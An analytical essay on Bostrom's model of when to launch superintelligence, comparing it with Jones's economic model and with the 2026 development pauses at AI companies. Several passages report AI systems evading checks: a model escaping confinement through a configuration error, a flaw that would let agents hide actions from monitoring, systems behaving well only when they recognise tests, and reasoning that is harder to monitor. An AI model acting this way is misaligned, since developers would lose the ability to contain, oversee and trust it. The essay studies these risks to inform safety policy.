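| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 44% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 72% |
| The same, and extra years have diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 61% |

The waits are Bostrom's. The break-even risks, above which launching is worse than never launching, follow from his formulas. The refinements largely cancel out in their effect on the waits, but they greatly lower the break-even risks.

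### Discounting later years

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year, and one a century from now counts a twentieth as much. The discount reflects only impatience, because the mortality hazard already accounts for the chance of dying first. Ord's objection to discounting other people's welfare is weaker here, because people are free to be as impatient as they like about their own lives.

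Discounting reduces 40 years of ordinary life to the equivalent of 18, and 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much. Doubling the longer lifespan to 2,800 years would add the equivalent of less than five months.

Suppose the risk is 20% and people are deciding whether to wait another year. Without discounting, they gain 29.5 years of life expectancy from the lower risk, plus one ordinary year before the launch. They lose 28 years because they might die before the launch. With discounting, the lower risk is worth only 0.7 years, the ordinary year still counts as one, and the loss is 1.4 years. The ordinary year rises from about a thirtieth of the gain from waiting to more than half. People who discount have less to gain from a launch, so they are more reluctant to risk the next few decades on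 it.

With a discount rate of ρ, the stopping risk becomes

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r),

which falls from 18.6% without discounting to 15.1% at 3%. Higher rates lengthen the wait further. Starting from a 20% risk, it is 1.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 3.8 years at 5%.

### A better life after the launch

If life after the launch is twice as good, the discounted value of success rises from 33 years to 65, while a year before the launch still counts as one. At a 20% risk, waiting a year then gains 2.4 years and loses 2.9, so people should launch immediately. The stopping risk, at which people should stop waiting and launch, rises to 24.7%.

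Doubling the quality of life has this effect only because of the discount. Without a discount, doubling it would shorten the wait from 8 months to about 6, because a life of 1,400 years is already worth so much more than an ordinary year that making it better changes little.

The effect of discounting also depends on quality. These are the waits from a 50% risk:

| Discount rate | Life after launch as good as now | Life after launch twice as good |
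|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Impatient people care mostly about the next few decades. If a launch would not improve those decades, its main effect during them is the danger, so impatience is a reason to wait. But if a launch would make those decades much better, impatience is a reason to hurry, because each year of waiting replaces a very good year with an ordinary one.

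Bostrom notes that the effect reverses once the difference in quality is large enough, and his formula gives the point at which it does. Discounting shortens the wait if life after the launch is more than

1 + (m0 − m1) / r

times as good as life now. At 10% safety progress, that is only 1.23 times. At 1% progress, it is 3.4 times, so people who expect slow progress and a life twice as good should still wait longer if they are impatient. Bostrom's tables agree. At 1% progress and an initial risk of 80%, doubling the quality of life gives a wait of 22 years with a 1.5% discount rate and 31 years with a 5% rate.

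The refinements also matter far more when progress is slow. At 1% progress and a 50% risk, the best delay before launch is zero without discounting, 29 years with a 3% discount rate, zero again if life would be twice as good, and 4.4 years with diminishing returns.

### Why an unlimited prize does not justify any risk

If the only alternative were never to launch, a good enough life after the launch would make any gamble worthwhile. But people who wait may have a better chance of getting that life later.

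Suppose the risk is 50% and success would bring a life of unlimited value. Waiting a year reduces that value by 5.5% for people alive now, because they have a 2.5% chance of dying first and discount the later benefit by another 3%. But research during that year cuts the risk to 45%, which raises their chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%. They should wait because the gain is larger than the loss. Making the life a thousand times more valuable would multiply both equally, so they should still wait.

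As the prize grows, the stopping risk approaches

(m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r).

If research cuts the risk of the launch by 10% a year, even people who would gain a life of unlimited value should launch immediately only when the risk is below a limit. This limit is 34% with a 3% discount rate and 19% without one. At a 50% risk and the 3% rate, they should wait 3.6 years, only slightly less than the 4.1 years Bostrom finds when life after the launch is ten times as good as now. The limit reaches 100% only if research stops making the launch safer.

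### The coin flip

A coin flip that doubles your remaining life on heads and kills you immediately on tails doesn't change your life expectancy. If you have 40 years left, the flip gives you an even chance of 80 more years or none, which averages 40. Bostrom expects that few people would accept, even if the offer included $10,000 or an extra year of life for winning.

People who refuse value the second 40 years less than the first. Economists describe such preferences with *relative risk aversion*, written γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as someone gets more. At a γ of 0.26, having 1% more life reduces the value of a further year by about 0.26%. Bostrom uses the standard formula, in which x years of life have a value proportional to

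x^(1 − γ).

At a γ of zero, twice as much life is twice as valuable, and the coin flip is fair. At 0.26, twice as much life is only 1.67 times as valuable. People with this preference would accept the flip only if winning gave them at least 102 years instead of 80, or if the chance of dying was below 40%.

This offers a way to choose one's own γ. The table converts the largest risk that someone would take to double their remaining life into the largest risk they should take for 1,400 years instead of 40, without discounting or any change in quality:

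| Largest risk of death accepted to double remaining life | Relative risk aversion | Break-even risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97% |
| 40% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 42% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5% |

With Bostrom's value of γ, a person would accept almost a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that, and for them his conclusion that risk aversion changes little is too strong. If they would accept at most a 10% chance (a γ of about 0.85), the break-even risk falls by more than half. The wait changes less. With a starting risk of 20%, the 3% discount rate and twice the quality of life, it lengthens to about six years. Cautious people don't need to wait for decades, because with safety progress of 10% a year the risk soon falls to a level they can accept.

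Part of the 1.1-year wait in Bostrom's own version comes from counting life only from today, which treats someone who dies in a failed launch tomorrow as having had almost no life. The first year from now is then worth about 1/22 of a successful launch, compared with 1/65 without diminishing returns, so people gain a lot by living that year before risking a launch. At 1% safety progress and a 20% risk, this even produces an optimal wait of four days. A 50-year-old who also counted the years already lived would have little reason to wait those four days.

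### Where the 0.26 comes from

Bostrom bases γ on work in health economics, where researchers estimate how people value different lengths of life, partly to decide how much a treatment is worth. According to Bostrom, they typically find that the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85. He uses a power of 0.74, which gives a γ of 0.26, and also tries γ values of 0.15 and 0.35. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait is about two months when γ is 0.15 and 1.9 years when it is 0.35. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait ranges from 7.7 to 9 years.

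He cites two papers, one by Bleichrodt and Pinto from 2005 and one by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues from 2006. The second found that a power formula predicted people's answers best overall. But a formula that fits choices between ordinary lifespans may not fit choices between lifespans of many centuries. Under the power formula, going from 700 years to 1,400 multiplies the value of a life by 1.67, just as going from 20 to 40 does, and nobody has experience of such long lives to judge that by.

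Discounting partly hides this problem. Discounted at 3% and doubled in quality, the 1,400 years amount to 65, so Bostrom applies the formula only to ordinary lengths of life. Without discounting, the formula has to cover all 1,400 years, so the choice of formula matters more. Bostrom also tests an exponential formula, adjusted to have the same relative risk aversion at 65 years. Without discounting, the break-even risk for 1,400 years would be 93% with the power formula and 85% with the exponential one. If success brought a million years, the figures would be 99.9% and 85% respectively.

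Applying both a discount rate and a γ of 0.26 may also penalise distant years twice, unless the surveys separated impatience from aversion to risk. Impatient people would value a long life at less than its full length, so their answers could fit a power below 1 even if they had no other aversion to risk.

These waits all assume the constant 2.5% death rate. With the more realistic rate, which starts at 0.76% and rises with age, the four waits for a 20% starting risk increase from 8 months to about 8 years, from 2.6 years to about 10, from none to about 2 years, and from 1.1 years to about 4. How people value life after the launch also matters more, because doubling its quality now shortens the wait by eight years. For a 50% starting risk, all four waits are between 10 and 16 years.

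### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones reached a different conclusion about risk aversion. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), he asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth that AI could bring. His decision-maker is a *social planner*, an imaginary ruler who chooses whatever makes everyone's combined well-being largest.

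In the working paper's first model, the planner decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption (the goods and services people enjoy) by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, people live at the new level of consumption for ever.

The planner has to compare money with lives. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 each a year, so Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for the first year gains 10% of consumption and costs a 1% chance of losing something worth six times as much, or 6%. The planner should therefore start. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and additional goods become worth less. The planner should stop when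 the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, equals

growth rate / yearly extinction risk,

which is 10 in this example.

How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion (γ), which Jones applies to consumption instead of years of life. At a γ of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich, and accepts a 33% chance of extinction over that period. At a γ of 2, the value of extra consumption falls much faster as people get richer. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. At a γ of 3, the planner runs the AI for 2.4 years and accepts a 2% chance.

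These results also depend heavily on the yearly danger. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones says that both values are "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

The first model gives the same answer however many people the planner counts, because everyone shares equally in the gain and the danger. In Jones's second model, the answer depends on who is counted. The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each future date, including people not yet born, and discounts later well-being. This is a discounted form of the total view, not Bostrom's person-affecting view. For this planner, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, because Jones assumes that population grows at a fixed rate, so the lost tenth is never made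 up. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In the second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% yearly chance of dying, which gives them a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk at which adoption is worthwhile:

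| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a γ of 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a 7% risk of extinction. Under Jones's formula, a year at today's average American level of consumption has a value of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7, so unlimited wealth would make the average American only a sixth better off. This may seem too pessimistic about wealth, but Jones shows that at a γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds unappealing.

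Longer lives have a much larger effect. When γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk. Someone who already has plenty gains little from more goods but still benefits from another good year of life.

Discounting and mortality together make the planner value the whole future as much as 50 years at a steady level of well-being. Halving the death rate raises this to 67 years. That increase would justify a 25% risk even if nobody got any richer, which is why the figures for a γ of 2 and 3 are both slightly above 25%.

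Jones also tries a lower discount rate, which gives more weight to future generations. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls to 3.1% at a γ of 2 and 0.9% at 3, because it would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%. It rises this far only because the planner can't wait for a safer launch, so the result doesn't contradict the total view's preference for safety.

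The 91% also depends on an assumption about births. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. If instead the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the population doubles only once, and the acceptable risk is at most 50%.

### Adding a pause and spending on safety

Jones's planner cannot make AI safer, and in the first model the economy grows only while AI is running. Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarises and extends Jones's paper, changes both assumptions.

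He first assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. With a γ close to 1, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner now runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, because people who will get richer anyway have less reason to risk extinction for faster growth. The total risk of extinction falls from about 31% to 14%.

Next, he considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI raises growth to 30%. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%, and at best it raises the value of the future by 3.3%. Otherwise it lowers welfare, by around 0.4% in some cases, because people have to wait for the growth.

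In Jones's model, a more cautious planner gains less from making AI safer, because the total danger depends on how long the AI runs and a cautious planner runs it for less time. By Jones's rule, a planner with a γ of 2 would use an AI that brought 30% growth for only about five years and face a 5% risk, so removing a tenth of that risk would save half a percentage point. A planner with a γ of 1 would run it for decades and so has much more danger to remove. In Bostrom's model, all the danger comes at the launch, so cautious people always have a reason to make the AI safer.

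Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause if the danger falls by 10% or 20% each year. He originally found that a pause was best only if safety progress was fast and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he reported that his code had sometimes settled on a local optimum rather than the best solution overall. The corrected code gives pauses in some cases where he had found none, so his original results understate the case for waiting.

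Jones's later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), starts from what the United States in effect spent on reducing deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. At the $10 million per life used in his earlier paper, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, or two and a half years' consumption, which suggests how large a justified budget could be. Lewis's estimate of $9,200 per year of life saved is also far below the $250,000 at which Americans value such a year.

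Relative risk aversion hardly affects this calculation. It determines how much people would value becoming far richer, but what they would pay for a small reduction in risk depends on how much they value their lives today. Someone can therefore disagree with Jones about the benefits of AI and still agree with him about paying for safety.

### Why Jones and Bostrom disagree about risk aversion

For Jones, AI is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction or a one-in-fifty chance, depending on γ. Bostrom finds that γ changes the wait by a year or two. Jones compares values of 1, 2 and 3, while Bostrom never goes above 0.35. Bostrom could not simply adopt Jones's values, because in his formula a γ of 1 or more would make immediate death infinitely bad. Nobody would then accept the slightest risk of it, however long a life they were offered in return. Jones avoids this by applying the curve to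 consumption and giving death a value of zero.

The more important difference is that Jones's planner mostly stands to gain wealth, while Bostrom's people mostly stand to gain years of life. In Jones's own results, γ matters much less when AI also lengthens lives. Raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 1.9% when AI brings only 10% growth, but only from 29% to 27% when AI also halves the death rate.

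Jones's planner would accept even more risk if AI could extend life as much as Bostrom assumes. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years and 10% growth, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 50% at a γ of 2 and 48% at a γ of 3. Bostrom's break-even risk with a 3% discount rate is 44%. The two models give similar results when they assume the same benefit, even though they count different people and start from different death rates.

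Suppose a successful launch made everyone infinitely rich without lengthening their lives, and the wealth made each year of life a sixth better, as it does in Jones's model when γ is 2. Bostrom's break-even risk would then fall from 97% to 14%. With 10% safety progress and no discounting, the stopping risk would be 2.7%, and people facing a 20% risk today should wait 19 years instead of 8 months.

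## Where in development a pause is worth most

The waiting times calculated so far assume that safety research removes the same share of the risk every year, and that someone could launch superintelligence today. But no superintelligence exists yet, and researchers may learn more from a few months with the finished system than from years of work on weaker ones. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 ends when a superintelligence that could be deployed first exists, a moment he calls AGI capability. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and launch. He thinks the length of Phase 1 depends mostly on technical difficulty and investment, which are hard to change, while company leaders or governments may be able to choose the length of Phase 2.

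### The burst of safety progress

In Phase 1, safety researchers study earlier systems without knowing which algorithms the final one will use. After capability, they can run the real system in confinement, look for ways it fails and put it to work on safety research. Bostrom expects fast progress at first and slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems. He tries out eight scenarios. In the third, capability is five years away and the risk falls as follows:

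| Stage | Length | Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at the end of the stage, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| Start of the pause | 0.3 years | 70% | 27% |
| Following year | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| After that | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

The shares are yearly rates, so 0.3 years at 70% a year removes about 30% of the risk. The first 1.3 years of the pause remove 48% of the risk that remains when capability is reached. Work at the Phase 1 rate would take nearly 13 years to remove as much.

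Bostrom keeps the 3% discount rate, doubled quality of life and mild risk aversion from his earlier model. If the risk today is 1%, the best choice is to launch as soon as the system exists. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 5%, 9.4 months at 20%, 1.3 years at 50%, 2.2 years at 80% and 5.7 years at 99%.

The 1.3-year pause ends when the burst does. While research removes 25% of the risk a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 9%. When progress slows to 5% a year, that threshold rises to about 31%. Someone who started from a 50% risk now faces 20%, which is low enough to launch under the new threshold but was too high under the old one. Someone who started from 99% still faces 40% and has to wait about four more years.

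The best pause depends heavily on the schedule Bostrom chose. His eight scenarios and seven starting risks give 56 cases, and a pause is best in 44 of them. In 32 of those, the best pause ends on the day one of his stages ends. If he had made the burst last two years instead of 1.3, many of the best pauses would have lasted two years.

On the total view, the pause should continue beyond the burst. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and the same schedule, humanity should pause for 1.3 years even if the risk today is 1%, for about 20 years if it is 20%, and for about 66 years if it is 50%.

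### Reaching capability sooner

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well, to zero if that is best. In the same scenario, with a 50% risk today, the best plan is to reach capability at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch five years earlier than otherwise. Five more years of preparation would raise the chance of success from 74% to 80%, but deaths and discounting over that time would reduce the value of success to people alive now by 24%. If today's risk is 80% or more, launching earlier is not worthwhile.

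This result is the source of Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which compares AI development to a ship that should cross the open sea quickly and dock carefully. In the LessWrong discussion, he told a reader that a pause, if there is one, may be best as late as possible.

The case for hurrying is weaker than the case for pausing late because it depends on Bostrom's constant 2.5% death rate. With a more realistic rate, which starts at 0.76% and rises as people age, far fewer people die during a five-year delay. If the risk today is 50%, launching after 1.3 years instead of 6.3 gives a result about 2% worse with this rate, but about 3% better with the constant rate. If the risk is 20%, hurrying is still better. A late pause is still worthwhile with the rising rate and is sometimes longer, lasting 1.3 years at a risk of 20% or 50% and 6.3 years at 80% or above. Bostrom did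 not run the model with the rising rate.

The calculation also assumes that the burst is just as strong for a company that arrives five years early. That is doubtful, because researchers who have spent five years building ways to read a system's internal workings will get more out of their first months with it than researchers who have to invent those methods then. If skipping Phase 1 weakened the burst, the loss would exceed the 23% of the risk that Phase 1 removes directly.

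Another reader of Bostrom's forum version called this approach "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after a film about street racing, comparing it to a driver who accelerates towards a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last second. The model leaves out the risk of failing to stop, because it assumes that whoever reaches capability can always stop there. A company that has hired staff, borrowed money and made large promises to investors to get there may find it hard to stop for 15 months with a finished product, and its competitors may not stop at all. If hurrying makes the late pause less likely, a slower approach could be safer even if all of Bostrom's other numbers are right.

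### Launching when the tests allow it

In a further model, Bostrom no longer assumes that the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. The starting risk may be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely, so the average starting risk is 50%. Safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before. Researchers test the system each time this work removes another 20% of the remaining risk. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test.

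Suppose, to simplify, that the risk is either 5% or 80%, with even odds, so the average is 42.5%. A system with a 5% risk passes tests far more often than one with an 80% risk, so after one pass the chance that it is the safer kind rises to 83% and the average risk falls to 18%. A second pass lowers the average to 8%. If the system fails the first test instead, the average rises to 76%. The sensible rule is to launch after enough passes and to keep working after a failure.

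Such a rule does better than any fixed date because a fixed date is the same whether the system is safe or dangerous. A two-year wait wastes time if the system was already safe, and ends in the launch of a dangerous system if two years weren't enough to fix it. A decision-maker who sees test results can also ignore them and launch on the date they would have chosen without them, so free, honestly reported tests can't make the decision worse.

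In the scenario with capability five years away, the best fixed pause is 1.3 years, and the average risk at launch is 20.2%. Testing lengthens the average pause to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk to 17.3%. In another scenario, where progress is faster in the years after the burst, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk, because safe systems no longer have to wait as long as dangerous ones. Even the safest systems have to wait while they are tested. In the first scenario, people who knew that the starting risk was 1% would launch at once, but people who have to find out by testing wait 1.1 years on average.

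The gains are small, between 0.06% and 3.6% of the total value in the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to his hypothetical tests being weak. Researchers run only two during the whole 1.3-year burst. They can use the tests to distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but hardly a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, since the first passes 90% of the time and the second 80%. Frequent, sensitive tests would be worth more.

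The model leaves out the possibility that a system may behave well only because it recognises the test. In that case dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, so a pass is no evidence of safety. Someone who still counted each pass as evidence would launch a deceptive system sooner than an honest one that occasionally failed. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if those in charge will let the results change their decision.

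### If death rates change before launch

The length of the pause also depends on how many people die while it lasts. A treatment for ageing, perhaps found with narrow AI, would lengthen it, as in the basic model, whereas AI systems just short of superintelligence might shorten it by making the world more dangerous. Bostrom models both cases by changing the yearly death rate at the moment of capability. The table gives his best pauses in the same scenario:

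| Risk today | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Falls to 0.07% | Falls to 0.07%, with a lower discount rate of 1.5% | Doubles to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | None |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 5.7 years | 15 years | 31 years | 1.3 years |

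People who hardly ever die would still launch within a few years at a 20% risk, because they are impatient and expect life to be twice as good afterwards. At a 3% discount rate, waiting a year loses them about 3% of what success is worth, down from 5.5% when they also had a 2.5% chance of dying that year. The treatment for ageing removes less than half of the loss from waiting, and the discount accounts for nearly all the rest. Bostrom notes that even if nobody died, launching could still be best eventually.

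He thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better. New drugs have to pass trials and then reach billions of people, whereas a new weapon can kill many people soon after someone builds it. He mentions engineered diseases, swarms of armed drones, political breakdown and a major war over AI itself.

Such dangers would have to be enormous to shorten the pause by much. Doubling the death rate from 2.5% to 5% would add about 200 million deaths a year, more than the Second World War caused in six years. The best pause would still be 1.3 years if the risk today is 50%. A smaller danger, such as a war that killed ten million people, would hardly change the calculation.

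Bostrom's model places the whole risk from superintelligence at the launch, so it leaves out the chance that the finished system escapes while researchers study it. If each year of the pause carried a 2.5% chance that the system escaped and killed everyone, every living person would face the same extra risk as if the ordinary death rate had doubled, and the pauses would shrink to those in the last column of the table. The pause would shrink far more on the total view, because an escape would end humanity, while ordinary deaths do not. With a 50% risk today, the best pause on that view would fall from 66 years to 1.3.

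Weaker systems have already escaped confinement. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September 2026, before any public release. A late pause is therefore much more valuable if developers can contain the system securely, and some of that security has to be in place before training starts.

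### How fast late-stage safety work goes

Bostrom gives no evidence for his figures of 70% and 25% a year, which he uses only to illustrate the pattern, but the best length of pause depends heavily on that pattern. Suppose there were no burst, and research kept removing 5% of the risk each year after capability is reached. With a 20% risk today, people alive now would launch without any pause, because they would gain too little by waiting. With a 50% risk, they would pause for about four years instead of 1.3, and would then launch at a risk of 32% instead of 20%.

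Some events of 2026 fit the idea of a burst. After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own confinement. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI repaired them, and training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had used the systems it was worried about to help make them safer, and the work took only weeks. Anthropic evidently expects similar help from its models. It bars a newly trained frontier model from working on its successors for the first 14 days, but exempts safety research.

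This is evidence about security, a kind of safety work that is unusually easy to check. An agent either escapes its confinement or it doesn't, so researchers can try thousands of attacks and count the successes. *Alignment*, the work of making a system want what its makers intend, has no such test. A model can write a hundred plausible proposals for making its successor trustworthy, but people still have to work out which are right. Automated research speeds up alignment only as far as people can judge the results, so the speed of the September repairs is weak evidence about whether a few months could remove 30% of the risk from a superintelligence.

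Other evidence, however, suggests that a company can fix problems quickly and still not know how much danger remains. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

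A repair can also go unused long after it is found. During the exercise, OpenAI's agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so every system that relied on the old one stayed open to attack for months.

More capable systems may also be harder to study. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, which lets researchers look for signs of deception or forbidden plans. OpenAI has reported that its newest model's reasoning became harder to monitor. If this continues, researchers will have less insight into the finished system than they had into its predecessors, just when Bostrom expects them to have more. The finished system would still offer opportunities that earlier ones can't, such as testing safeguards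 on the model itself. But the burst of safety progress would be weaker, and researchers could spend the first months of it recovering methods that used to work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, and the blogger thezvi disagree about how much careful work can achieve. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. In Bostrom's terms, Amodei expects a high rate of safety progress and thezvi a low one. Evidence from today's systems can't settle the disagreement, because the two agree about those systems.

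### The pauses of 2026

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an "extra year or two". *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a call to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research can catch up. This is close to the 1.3 years that Bostrom's model gives for a 50% risk. The timing may differ, since Bostrom's pause starts when a superintelligence is ready and Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin earlier.

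The pauses companies have actually made are much shorter. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a month. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic was using the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft and misuse. No incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own software.

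Amodei also wants a law that would keep a much stronger new model from helping to build the next one for 60 to 90 days. The table applies the rates from Bostrom's scenario to each of these periods:

| Period | Length | Risk removed if it starts at capability | Risk removed in Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule for new models | 14 days | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 13% | 0.6% |
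| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 18% to 26% | 0.8% to 1.3% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 43% to 50% | 5% to 10% |

If Bostrom's rates are roughly right, a six-week pause at the right moment achieves more than a two-year pause at the wrong one. Anthropic's training delay comes at the wrong moment according to his model, because the AI system that the company wants to make safe does not exist yet. The 14-day rule and the proposed legal wait are better placed, since both begin after training, when researchers have the actual system to work with. The training delay still has a justification that the table can't show, since a company has to secure its computers before it trains a system worth stealing.

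The delay is also partial, since Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. If so, a year with six weeks taken out would still include as much development as about 21 months at the old pace.

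Some of the new proposals are closer to Bostrom's testing model than to a delay with a fixed end date. Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and a government agency could extend the legal wait. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a ceiling on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability, which would be raised in steps. A company would have to prove that it had reliable safeguards for each level before moving up to it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article. The first check would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rule, which matters because a test in Bostrom's model is worth nothing if nobody has to act on its result.

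Competition limits how long any one company can wait. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports his view that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A three-month lead would cover most of the 0.3-year stretch in which Bostrom expects the fastest progress. A pause of 1.3 years would require an agreement among the American companies and probably one with China.

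Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law could solve that problem within the United States. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both suspend their largest training runs for a limited time, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle.

He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful countries or to the military, and a short ban may become permanent. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A LessWrong reader objected that most of these describe a pause that fails, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms.

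## Conflicts among people alive today

The waits calculated so far maximise the total expected years of life for everyone alive today, but few individuals would choose the same wait for themselves. Bostrom accepts this, and writes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

### The best date at different ages

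Suppose again that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Under the constant hazard, someone with ten years left has a 10% chance of dying each year. Their stopping risk is 48%, which is already above the launch risk, so they should want the launch today. Someone with 60 years left has a 1.7% chance of dying each year. Their stopping risk is 13%, so they should want to wait about four years.

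Four years is far too short for a real 20-year-old, whose chance of dying this year is closer to 0.07% than 1.7%. The table repeats the calculation with a death rate that starts at 0.07% at age 20 and rises by 7% a year. With this rate, a 20-year-old still lives 60 more years on average. Bostrom did not calculate any of these waits, but the formula and the other inputs are his.

| Age | Average years left | Wait at 20% risk, constant hazard | Wait at 20% risk, rising death rate | Wait at 50% risk, rising death rate |
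|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 4 years | 21 years | 26 years |
| 40 | 41 | 10 months | 13 years | 18 years |
| 60 | 25 | None | 5 years | 11 years |
| 85 | 10 | None | None | 2.5 years |

A 20-year-old should want to wait 21 years, because 20-year-olds already have the low death rate that a successful launch would give everyone. An immediate launch would expose them to a 20% chance of death, and for years it would protect them from almost nothing. If they wait until their early forties, researchers will have had time to reduce the launch risk to about 2%.

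The curve is only a rough fit. It overstates how long 85-year-olds have left, which is usually less than ten years. It also slightly overstates the death rate of people in their twenties, which hardly rises with age in rich countries. If the rate stayed at 0.07% until 30 and then climbed faster, the 20-year-old's wait would be about 24 years.

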